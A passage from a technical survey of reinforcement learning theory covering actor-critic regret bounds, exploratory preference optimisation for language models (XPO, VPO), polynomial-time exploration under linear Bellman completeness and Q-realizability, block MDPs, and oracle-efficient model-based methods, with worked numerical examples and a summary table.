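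Optimising the function and the policy together is still hard, and alternating between them can miss the joint optimum. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.5 and 1, and the candidates are the true function and a wrong one that predicts 0.55 and 0.4. The joint optimum combines the true function with the policy of playing action 2, for a score of 1. But if the current policy always plays action 1, the critic's step compares only the predictions for that action and selects the wrong candidate, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. The policy step then keeps action 1, because the wrong candidate predicts only 0.4 for action 2. With $\eta=0.01$, the penalty on the wrong candidate grows by 0.000025 per play, so it takes 2,000 plays to cancel the difference of 0.05.

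For linear MDPs with per-step rewards of at most 1, Yang and colleagues prove that VAC has regret of order

$$dH^2\sqrt K,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the number of features. This is a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound and a factor of $\sqrt d$ below the bound for LSVI-UCB. With $d=20$, $H=10$ and a million episodes, it comes to 2 per episode out of a possible 10, again with constants and logarithms set to 1. Unlike LSVI-UCB, VAC has no guarantee of polynomial running time, since the theorem assumes an exact joint maximum.

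Liu and colleagues extend MEX to two-player zero-sum games, where the same rate should apply. They give $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ for linear games, but they take the generalized eluder coefficient to be about $d$, even though the coefficient sums errors over all $H$ steps. Yang and colleagues obtain a coefficient of about $Hd$ for linear MDPs, and with this value the bound for games becomes $dH^2\sqrt K$.

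VAC avoids the growing policy class of other actor-critic methods because each of its policies is a softmax of a single linear function, however many updates the agent has made. If a policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{Bf_h(s,a)}$, its expected value under $f_h$ is at most $\log A/B$ below the greedy action's, as for NORA's actor. The proof uses $B=K\log A/(dH)$, which is about 11,500 for ten actions in the example above, so the loss is at most 0.0002 per step. The confidence bound depends on this large $B$ only through a logarithm.

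For general classes, the policies are softmax functions of the candidates, and the regret is of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{d_{\mathrm G}\,K\log(\mathcal NHK/\delta)},$$

where $d_{\mathrm G}$ is the generalized eluder coefficient and $\mathcal N$ is the largest covering number at any one step. The result assumes realizability and a stronger form of completeness than GOLF's, because the class must contain the backup of every candidate under every policy in $\mathcal P$. With a million functions at the next step, GOLF's condition involves at most a million backups, while VAC's can involve $10^{12}$, one for each pair of a candidate and a policy. Linear MDPs satisfy this condition too. Yang and colleagues leave experiments with VAC to future work.

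### Preference training of language models

The penalty takes its simplest form when developers train a language model on human preferences. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token, so transitions are deterministic. An episode produces a complete response $\tau$. As in the earlier preference-based setting, the agent receives only comparisons, here between two responses $\tau$ and $\tilde\tau$ to the same prompt. The first is preferred with probability $\sigma(r(\tau)-r(\tilde\tau))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

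Training usually starts from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and aims to maximise

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[r(\tau)-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\Big].$$

The second term keeps the new model close to the reference, and $\kappa$ sets its strength. If $V$ is the highest achievable value for a given prompt, the best policy satisfies

$$\kappa\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}=r(\tau)-V.$$

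Every policy therefore implies a reward function, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, and this constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to fit the policy to the preferences without a separate reward model.

Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, has them compared, and refits. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even with one prompt and two possible responses. If the reference model almost never gives the better response, online DPO may never sample it. For small $\kappa$ and a suitable reference model, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\kappa)}$ rounds. With $\kappa=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

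Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\;\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau^i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\log\frac{\pi(\tau_+^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_+^i)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(\tau_-^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_-^i)}\Big).$$

In each round, XPO compares a response from the current model with a response $\tilde\tau^i$ from the reference model. The preferred response is $\tau_+^i$ and the other is $\tau_-^i$. The first sum lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, and the second is the DPO loss.

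To see why this makes the agent optimistic, average the formula for the best policy over responses from the reference model:

$$V-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tilde\tau)]=\kappa\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde\tau)-\log\pi(\tilde\tau)\big].$$

The left side is the improvement over the reference model that is possible if the policy's implied reward function is correct. On the right side, only $-\log\pi(\tilde\tau)$ depends on the policy, so lowering the probability of the reference responses raises the predicted improvement. XPO therefore trades off predicted value against loss, as MEX does.

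For example, suppose the reference model gives response 1 with probability 0.99 and response 2 with probability 0.01, and $\kappa=0.1$. One candidate reward function assigns 0.5 and 0.4 to the two responses, and another assigns 0.5 and 1. As long as the agent has seen only response 1, both fit the data equally well, and online DPO doesn't favor either. The predicted improvement over the reference model is 0.0004 under the first candidate and 0.086 under the second, so XPO picks the second. Its policy gives response 2 with probability 0.6, so the agent soon samples that response and learns which candidate is right.

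XPO's loss avoids both of the inner optimisation problems in MEX's loss. The penalty for moving away from the reference model replaces the maximum over next actions with a closed-form expression, and because transitions are deterministic, there is no next-state variance to subtract. Training is then an ordinary minimisation over policies, but it is not convex for neural networks, and the theory assumes that the agent finds the minimum.

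Xie and colleagues prove that, under structural conditions like those for GOLF, XPO is sample-efficient even if the reference model rarely gives good responses. The result also applies outside language modelling, to any problem with a random start state and deterministic transitions. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data.

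Cen and colleagues published a similar method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), shortly before XPO. VPO adds the predicted value to the fit of the reward function for online learning, and subtracts it to learn cautiously from a fixed dataset. Its online guarantee covers linear rewards and treats each response as a single action. According to Xie and colleagues, the number of samples in that guarantee depends exponentially on the strength of the pull towards the reference model, which XPO's guarantee avoids. Exploration also helped in experiments with VPO.

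## Extra structure that allows polynomial-time exploration

Replacing a confidence set with a penalty still leaves a search that can take exponential time. In linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB avoids this search by adding bonuses and runs in polynomial time. But the linear MDP assumption is strong because it requires the backup of every function to be linear. Several weaker assumptions also reduce both the running time and the number of episodes. Most involve deterministic transitions or a supervised-learning routine that is assumed to be efficient.

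### Linear Bellman completeness

Linear Bellman completeness requires only that the backups of linear functions be linear. ELEANOR needs few episodes under this assumption, but nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* that both of the usual ways to explore fail in this setting.

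Bonuses fail because they are not linear, as we saw with ELEANOR. Suppose each state has a single action and a single feature $x$ between −1 and 1, and the next state has the same $x$. The backup of $\theta x$ is $\theta x$, so the assumption holds. With one feature, the LSVI-UCB bonus is proportional to $|x|$, and so is its backup. If the values of $x$ are spread evenly around zero, the best linear fit to $|x|$ is zero. The regression at the earlier step then removes the bonus, so the agent is no longer optimistic.

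ELEANOR uses only linear functions, but its confidence set is non-convex, like GOLF's, because of the maximum over next actions. For example, if an action with feature 1 gives no reward and leads to a state whose two actions have features 1 and −1, then $\theta_1$ must be close to $|\theta_2|$ to fit the data. The parameters $(\theta_1, \theta_2) = (1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ satisfy this, but their average, $(1,0)$, does not.

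The first polynomial-time algorithm, FRANCIS (2020), requires that for every direction in the feature space, some policy reaches features along it. In 2024 Golowich and Moitra removed this requirement by constructing bonuses whose backups stay linear. However, the number of episodes and the running time are polynomials in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power proportional to the number of actions, so both grow exponentially with the number of actions. Golowich and Moitra also assume that the parameters of the Q-functions have bounded norm, which linear Bellman completeness does not guarantee.

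### Finding every feature direction

If transitions are deterministic, running time need not grow exponentially with the number of actions. The start state and rewards can still be random, so the agent may never see the same state twice. In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case that adds noise to its estimates only in directions the data do not cover. Noise in the other directions would have to exceed the estimation error and could grow exponentially over the horizon. But their algorithm needs a routine that maximises $\phi^\top\theta$ over all states and actions, which could mean searching through every possible image when the states are images. The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by checking each action if there are finitely many.

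Their algorithm explores one step of the episode at a time. For step $h$, it keeps a subspace $\mathcal S_h$, initially $\{0\}$, spanned by the feature directions found so far.

1. Choose a basis of the directions orthogonal to $\mathcal S_h$. For each basis vector $\theta$, invent a reward of $\phi_h^\top\theta$ at step $h$ and zero before it. Use fitted Q-iteration to find one policy that maximises this reward and another that minimises it.
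2. Run both policies and count how often the feature at step $h$ lies outside $\mathcal S_h$.
3. If this happens often enough, store the policy, add one new direction to $\mathcal S_h$ and start again from stage 1.
4. If it happens rarely for every basis vector, move on to step $h+1$.

The subspace can grow at most $d$ times, so the loop soon ends.

Fitted Q-iteration is exact in this setting. Each regression target is the value of the next state. The target has no noise because the transition is deterministic, and completeness makes it exactly linear in the features. For example, if the data contain the features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with targets 2 and 5, the parameter must be $(2,3)$, which also gives correct predictions for every other feature. If the data do not span the whole feature space, the fit is still exact within their span, and the policies stored for earlier steps ensure that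 features outside the span are rare.

The maximising policy therefore achieves the largest possible $\phi_h^\top\theta$ from almost every start state, not just on average, which makes stage 4 safe. If any policy leaves $\mathcal S_h$ from some start state, its feature has a nonzero component along some basis vector. The maximising or minimising policy for that vector then also leaves $\mathcal S_h$ from that start state. There are at most $2d$ such policies, so if each leaves with probability at most $p$, no policy leaves with probability above about $2dp$.

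With random start states, the direction of a newly observed feature may never recur. So in stage 3, instead of adding that feature, the algorithm looks for a direction that a fresh batch of features will span with high probability. Such directions exist because, among $n+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ can lie outside the span of the others. If the vectors are independent draws from one distribution, the last one lies outside the span of the first $n$ with probability at most $d/(n+1)$. For $d=20$ and $n=2{,}000$, this bound is about 1%.

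When features are nearly parallel, small noise in the rewards can cause large errors in the estimated parameters. For example, the features $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.001)$ determine both parameters if there is no noise, but an error of 0.1 in one target changes the second parameter by 100. For each step, the algorithm therefore also finds $d$ policies such that any other policy's average feature is, up to a small error, a linear combination of theirs with coefficients between −2 and 2. It plays these policies, estimates the rewards by regression, and runs fitted Q-iteration once more as if the estimates were exact. Because it estimates rewards rather than Q-functions, it needs a norm bound only on the reward parameters.

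The algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in polynomially many episodes and operations, but the polynomial is large. With the recommended settings, the tests in stage 2 alone can take on the order of $d^8H^7/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when each step's reward is at most 1. For $d=20$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that is about $10^{18}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem bounds sample complexity rather than regret, and the standard conversion to a regret bound gives only the $K^{2/3}$ rate. The general problem, with random transitions and many actions, remains open.

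### Frozen Policy Iteration

As with completeness in general, adding features can break linear Bellman completeness. Linear $Q^\pi$ realizability, which requires every policy's Q-function to be linear in the known features, still holds when features are added, but it does not imply completeness. For example, suppose two actions in the start state have the same feature vector but lead to different states, each worth 0.5 and each with its own feature. Every policy's Q-function is linear. But a linear function can assign 1 to one of these states and 0 to the other, and its backup then takes different values at the two actions. That backup is not linear, because a linear function must assign the same value to actions with the same feature vector.

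*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time online algorithm under this assumption. Transitions are again deterministic, but start states and rewards can be random. Earlier algorithms needed a simulator, a search over a confidence set, or a solver for classification problems that can be NP-hard.

Policy iteration estimates the current policy's value from observed returns and then improves the policy. Earlier returns came from older policies, so they may no longer be valid. With a simulator, the agent can go back to the same states and collect new returns. Ke and colleagues instead make sure the old returns stay valid.

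For each step, the agent keeps a dataset of features and returns. As with LSVI-UCB, $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$ measures the uncertainty about an action. We call a state covered if this is at most $\epsilon$ for all its actions. The algorithm has three rules:

- In a covered state, take the action with the highest estimated value. In any other state, take an action whose uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$.
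- After the episode, find the last step with an uncertain action. Add that state and action to the data, along with the total reward from that step onwards, and discard the rest of the episode.
- Estimate values in a covered state using only the data that first made it covered.

The third rule prevents later data from changing the policy in covered states. From the recorded action onwards, the agent passed only through covered states. Since transitions are deterministic, every later policy would follow the same path from there. The recorded return therefore remains an unbiased estimate of the current policy's value, even if the policy has changed elsewhere.

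By the determinant argument, the agent can take an uncertain action at any given step of the episode only about $2d/\epsilon^2$ times, up to a logarithm. If each step's reward is at most 1, the agent's loss in an episode with no uncertain actions is at most of order $H\sqrt{dH}\,\epsilon$. Choosing $\epsilon$ so that this loss equals $\varepsilon$ gives at most order $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes that are more than $\varepsilon$ suboptimal, again up to a logarithm.

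Freezing a policy also freezes its small mistakes, so a fixed $\epsilon$ cannot give $\sqrt K$ regret. Ke and colleagues therefore maintain several datasets, with $\epsilon=1/2,1/4,1/8$ and so on, and explore for a finer level only among actions that look nearly optimal at the coarser ones. The regret is then of order

$$dH^3\sqrt K,$$

up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is of order $HAK^2$ times a polynomial in $d$. For $d=20$ and $H=10$, the bound falls below the trivial $HK$ after four million episodes, with constants and logarithms set to 1. If the Q-functions are only within $\kappa$ of linear, the bound grows by order $\sqrt d\,H^2\kappa K$.

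The algorithm did better with freezing than without it on two simple simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and an inverted pendulum. The argument does not extend to random transitions, because even if one trajectory stays in covered states, others from the same state and action may not.

### VALOR and the tree of action sequences

The methods so far need known features. An agent that observes images has none and must rely on a general function class. VALOR, the algorithm by Dann and colleagues that optimises values and policies separately, handles such classes in block MDPs with at most $M$ hidden states per step and deterministic hidden transitions. Because the transitions are deterministic, the agent can return to a hidden state by repeating the actions that led there, although it sees a different image each time.

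VALOR does a depth-first search through the tree of action sequences. With two actions and twenty steps, there are more than a million complete sequences, but with five hidden states per step there are only 100 hidden states. To avoid exploring the same hidden state repeatedly, VALOR samples observations at the end of each new sequence. It then uses the linear programming oracle to find the highest and lowest average value that these observations can have under the value functions in $\mathcal G$ that agree with the values already stored for this step. If the two are close, VALOR uses their midpoint as the value and goes no deeper. Otherwise it explores the possible next actions, then uses the classification oracle to compute and store the value of the current hidden state.

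The test can also stop the search at an unexplored hidden state if all remaining functions agree on its value. This value is approximately right because the true function is among them, but the agent has no data on how to act there. VALOR therefore plays its policy and compares the average return with the predicted return. If the average is too low, the policy has probably reached such a state, and VALOR continues the search along the paths it has just taken.

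Realizability is enough for VALOR, because it stores a separate value for each hidden state it explores. In fitted value iteration without completeness, errors can double at every step, but here they only add up. When total reward is at most 1, VALOR finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in about

$$\frac{M^3H^8A\log(|\mathcal G||\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^5}$$

episodes, up to other logarithmic factors, with order $MAH^2/\varepsilon$ calls to the linear programming oracle and fewer to the classification oracle. For $M=5$, $H=10$, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 10,000 calls. With a million value functions and a million policies, however, the bound on the number of episodes is nearly $10^{17}$. If hidden transitions are random, the agent cannot reliably return to a given hidden state, so it cannot store values in this way.

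### Regression on pairs of observations

In a general block MDP, the hidden states change at random, and regression on single observations is not enough for exploration, as the cryptographic separation showed. Rohatgi and Foster prove that regression on pairs of observations is enough for every class of decoders. In this regression, the mean label depends only on the hidden states behind the two observations.

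An exploring agent has no labels, so it makes its own. For each action $a$, it collects real pairs $(x,x')$, where $x'$ followed $x$ after action $a$, and labels them 1. It also combines $x$ with an observation $x'$ from a different episode, in which the agent took a random action, and labels these fake pairs 0. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that a pair is real is

$$\frac{P(x'\mid x,a)}{P(x'\mid x,a)+F(x')},$$

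where $F$ is the distribution of $x'$ in the fake pairs. The probability of seeing a particular picture in a given hidden state cancels, so only the hidden states matter. Suppose action $a$ leads from $x$ to hidden state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 otherwise, and both are equally common in the fake pairs. The ratio is then $0.9/1.4\approx0.64$ for every picture of state 1 and $0.1/0.6\approx0.17$ for every picture of state 2. The agent can therefore group pictures that have similar ratios and train a policy to reach each group. These policies provide the data for the next step.

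Rohatgi and Foster also prove the converse, that an efficient algorithm for full exploration yields an efficient algorithm for regression on pairs, under the mild condition that the agent can always recognise two special hidden states. Given a regression problem with pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ and labels $y$, they simulate a two-step block MDP. The agent sees $x_1$, and its action is a guess $a$ for $y$. It then sees $x_2$ with probability $1-(a-y)^2$ and otherwise one of the special states. To reach a particular hidden state as often as possible, the agent must predict $y$ well for the pairs in which $x_2$ comes from that state. An exploration algorithm returns such a policy for every hidden state, and regression on $x_2$ alone identifies which policy to use for each pair.

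Regression on single observations is enough if the agent can reset the environment to observations it has already seen. The agent stores a list of observations and repeatedly resets to a random one, takes a random action and records the next observation $x'$. To learn about the $i$-th stored observation and action $a$, the agent labels $x'$ 1 if $x'$ came from that observation and action, and 0 otherwise. The first observation of the pair is now fixed, so the label's mean depends only on the hidden state behind $x'$. Together with the cryptographic separation, this shows that resets can reduce computation as well as the number of samples. Rohatgi and Foster's proof that regression on single observations is also necessary in this setting covers only labels without noise.

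The same approach does not carry over to low-rank MDPs, where the probability ratios can depend on every detail of $x'$. Rohatgi and Foster construct low-rank MDPs in which an unknown hyperplane separates the two hidden states at each step, so regression takes polynomial time. Exploration resembles opening a combination lock. Right and wrong actions lead to different distributions of observations, but under a standard cryptographic assumption about noisy linear equations, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish either from a fixed, uninformative distribution. A polynomial-time agent therefore cannot learn which actions are right, even with resets. This result is consistent with the guarantee for the low-rank actor-critic method, because that method uses a stronger routine that fits complete models of the transitions. Whether regression on pairs is enough for low-rank MDPs remains open.

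### Making few oracle calls

A single oracle call can require training a large network, and most algorithms make such calls in every episode. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reduces the number of calls, both for estimating a model and for planning, to order $H\log\log K$ if the agent knows $K$ in advance and order $H\log K$ otherwise.

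The DOERL algorithm divides the episodes into epochs and each epoch into $H$ segments. It plans once at the start of each segment and fits a model once at the end. Within a segment, it draws each episode's policy independently from a fixed mixture, so the episodes are independent and ordinary supervised learning applies. With $H=10$ and a million episodes, the first three epochs end after about 6,300, 112,000 and 474,000 episodes, and the fourth uses the rest, so the algorithm plans 40 times and fits 40 models. If the agent does not know the number of episodes $K$ in advance, it doubles the total number of episodes so far with each epoch and needs about 170 calls to each routine.

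For tabular MDPs, DOERL chooses the mixture $p$ for segment $h$ by maximising

$$\hat V(p)+\frac1\eta\sum_{s,a}\log\big(\tilde d_h(s,a;p)+\beta\big).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the return predicted by the model from the previous epoch, and $\tilde d_h$ is the estimated probability of visiting $(s,a)$ at step $h$, excluding very rare transitions. For small $\beta$, the logarithm grows as much when this probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 as when it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the agent has a strong incentive to explore rarely visited states.

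At the maximum, moving towards any other mixture $p'$ cannot increase the objective. Setting the derivative in that direction to at most zero gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{\tilde d_h(s,a;p')}{\tilde d_h(s,a;p)+\beta}\le SA+\eta\big(\hat V(p)-\hat V(p')\big).$$

Therefore, no policy with a high predicted return can visit a state much more often than the agent does, apart from the small $\beta$. So a model that fits the agent's data is also accurate for the policies that might be optimal.

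When total reward is at most 1, the regret bound for tabular MDPs is of order $\sqrt K$, which is the best possible dependence on $K$. The bound also contains a factor of $10^4(H+1)^5(SA)^6\sqrt H$, which is far from optimal. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the bound is no better than the trivial bound of $K$ until about $10^{35}$ episodes, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

For linear MDPs, Hu and colleagues replace the sum of logarithms with the log-determinants of the average feature matrices. The regret is of order $K^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt K$ for LSVI-UCB, but the number of calls stays small even with infinitely many states. The regret bound also contains a factor of $c^5$, where $c$ is an upper bound on the sum of $\|\mu_h(s')\|^{1/2}$ over all next states $s'$. With a single feature that always equals 1 and a next state drawn uniformly from $n$ states, this sum is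 $\sqrt n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, $c$ is 100 and $c^5$ is $10^{10}$, so the bound can still depend on the number of states.

The running time also depends on how long each call takes. For tabular MDPs, Hu and colleagues suggest solving the planning problem with interior-point methods. In the linear case, they assume a routine that returns the exact optimum over all mixtures of policies.

### Assumptions and their computational price

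The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Total reward is at most 1 for VALOR and DOERL, and each step's reward is at most 1 for the other methods with rewards. "Polynomial" in the third column means a polynomial number of episodes or samples.

| Setting | Further assumption | Regret or samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bellman completeness (Golowich and Moitra) | few actions, bounded Q-function parameters | polynomial for a fixed number of actions | polynomial for a fixed number of actions |
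| Linear Bellman completeness (Wu and colleagues) | deterministic transitions | polynomial | polynomial, given a routine that searches all states and actions |
| Linear Bellman completeness (Mhammedi and colleagues) | deterministic transitions | polynomial | polynomial, given the best action in each state |
| Linear $Q^\pi$ realizability (Ke and colleagues) | deterministic transitions | regret $dH^3\sqrt K$ | polynomial, of order $HAK^2$ |
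| Rich observations, VALOR (Dann and colleagues) | deterministic hidden transitions | $M^3H^8A\log(\lvert\mathcal G\rvert\lvert\Pi\rvert)/\varepsilon^5$ episodes | polynomially many classification and linear programming calls |
| Block MDP, no rewards (Rohatgi and Foster) | none | polynomial | regression on pairs of observations |
| Block MDP, no rewards (Rohatgi and Foster) | resets | polynomial | regression on single observations |
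| Tabular MDP, DOERL (Hu and colleagues) | realizable model class | regret of order $\sqrt K$ | order $H\log\log K$ estimation and planning calls |
| Linear MDP, DOERL (Hu and colleagues) | realizable model class, bounded $c$ | regret of order $K^{3/4}$ | order $H\log\log K$ estimation and planning calls |
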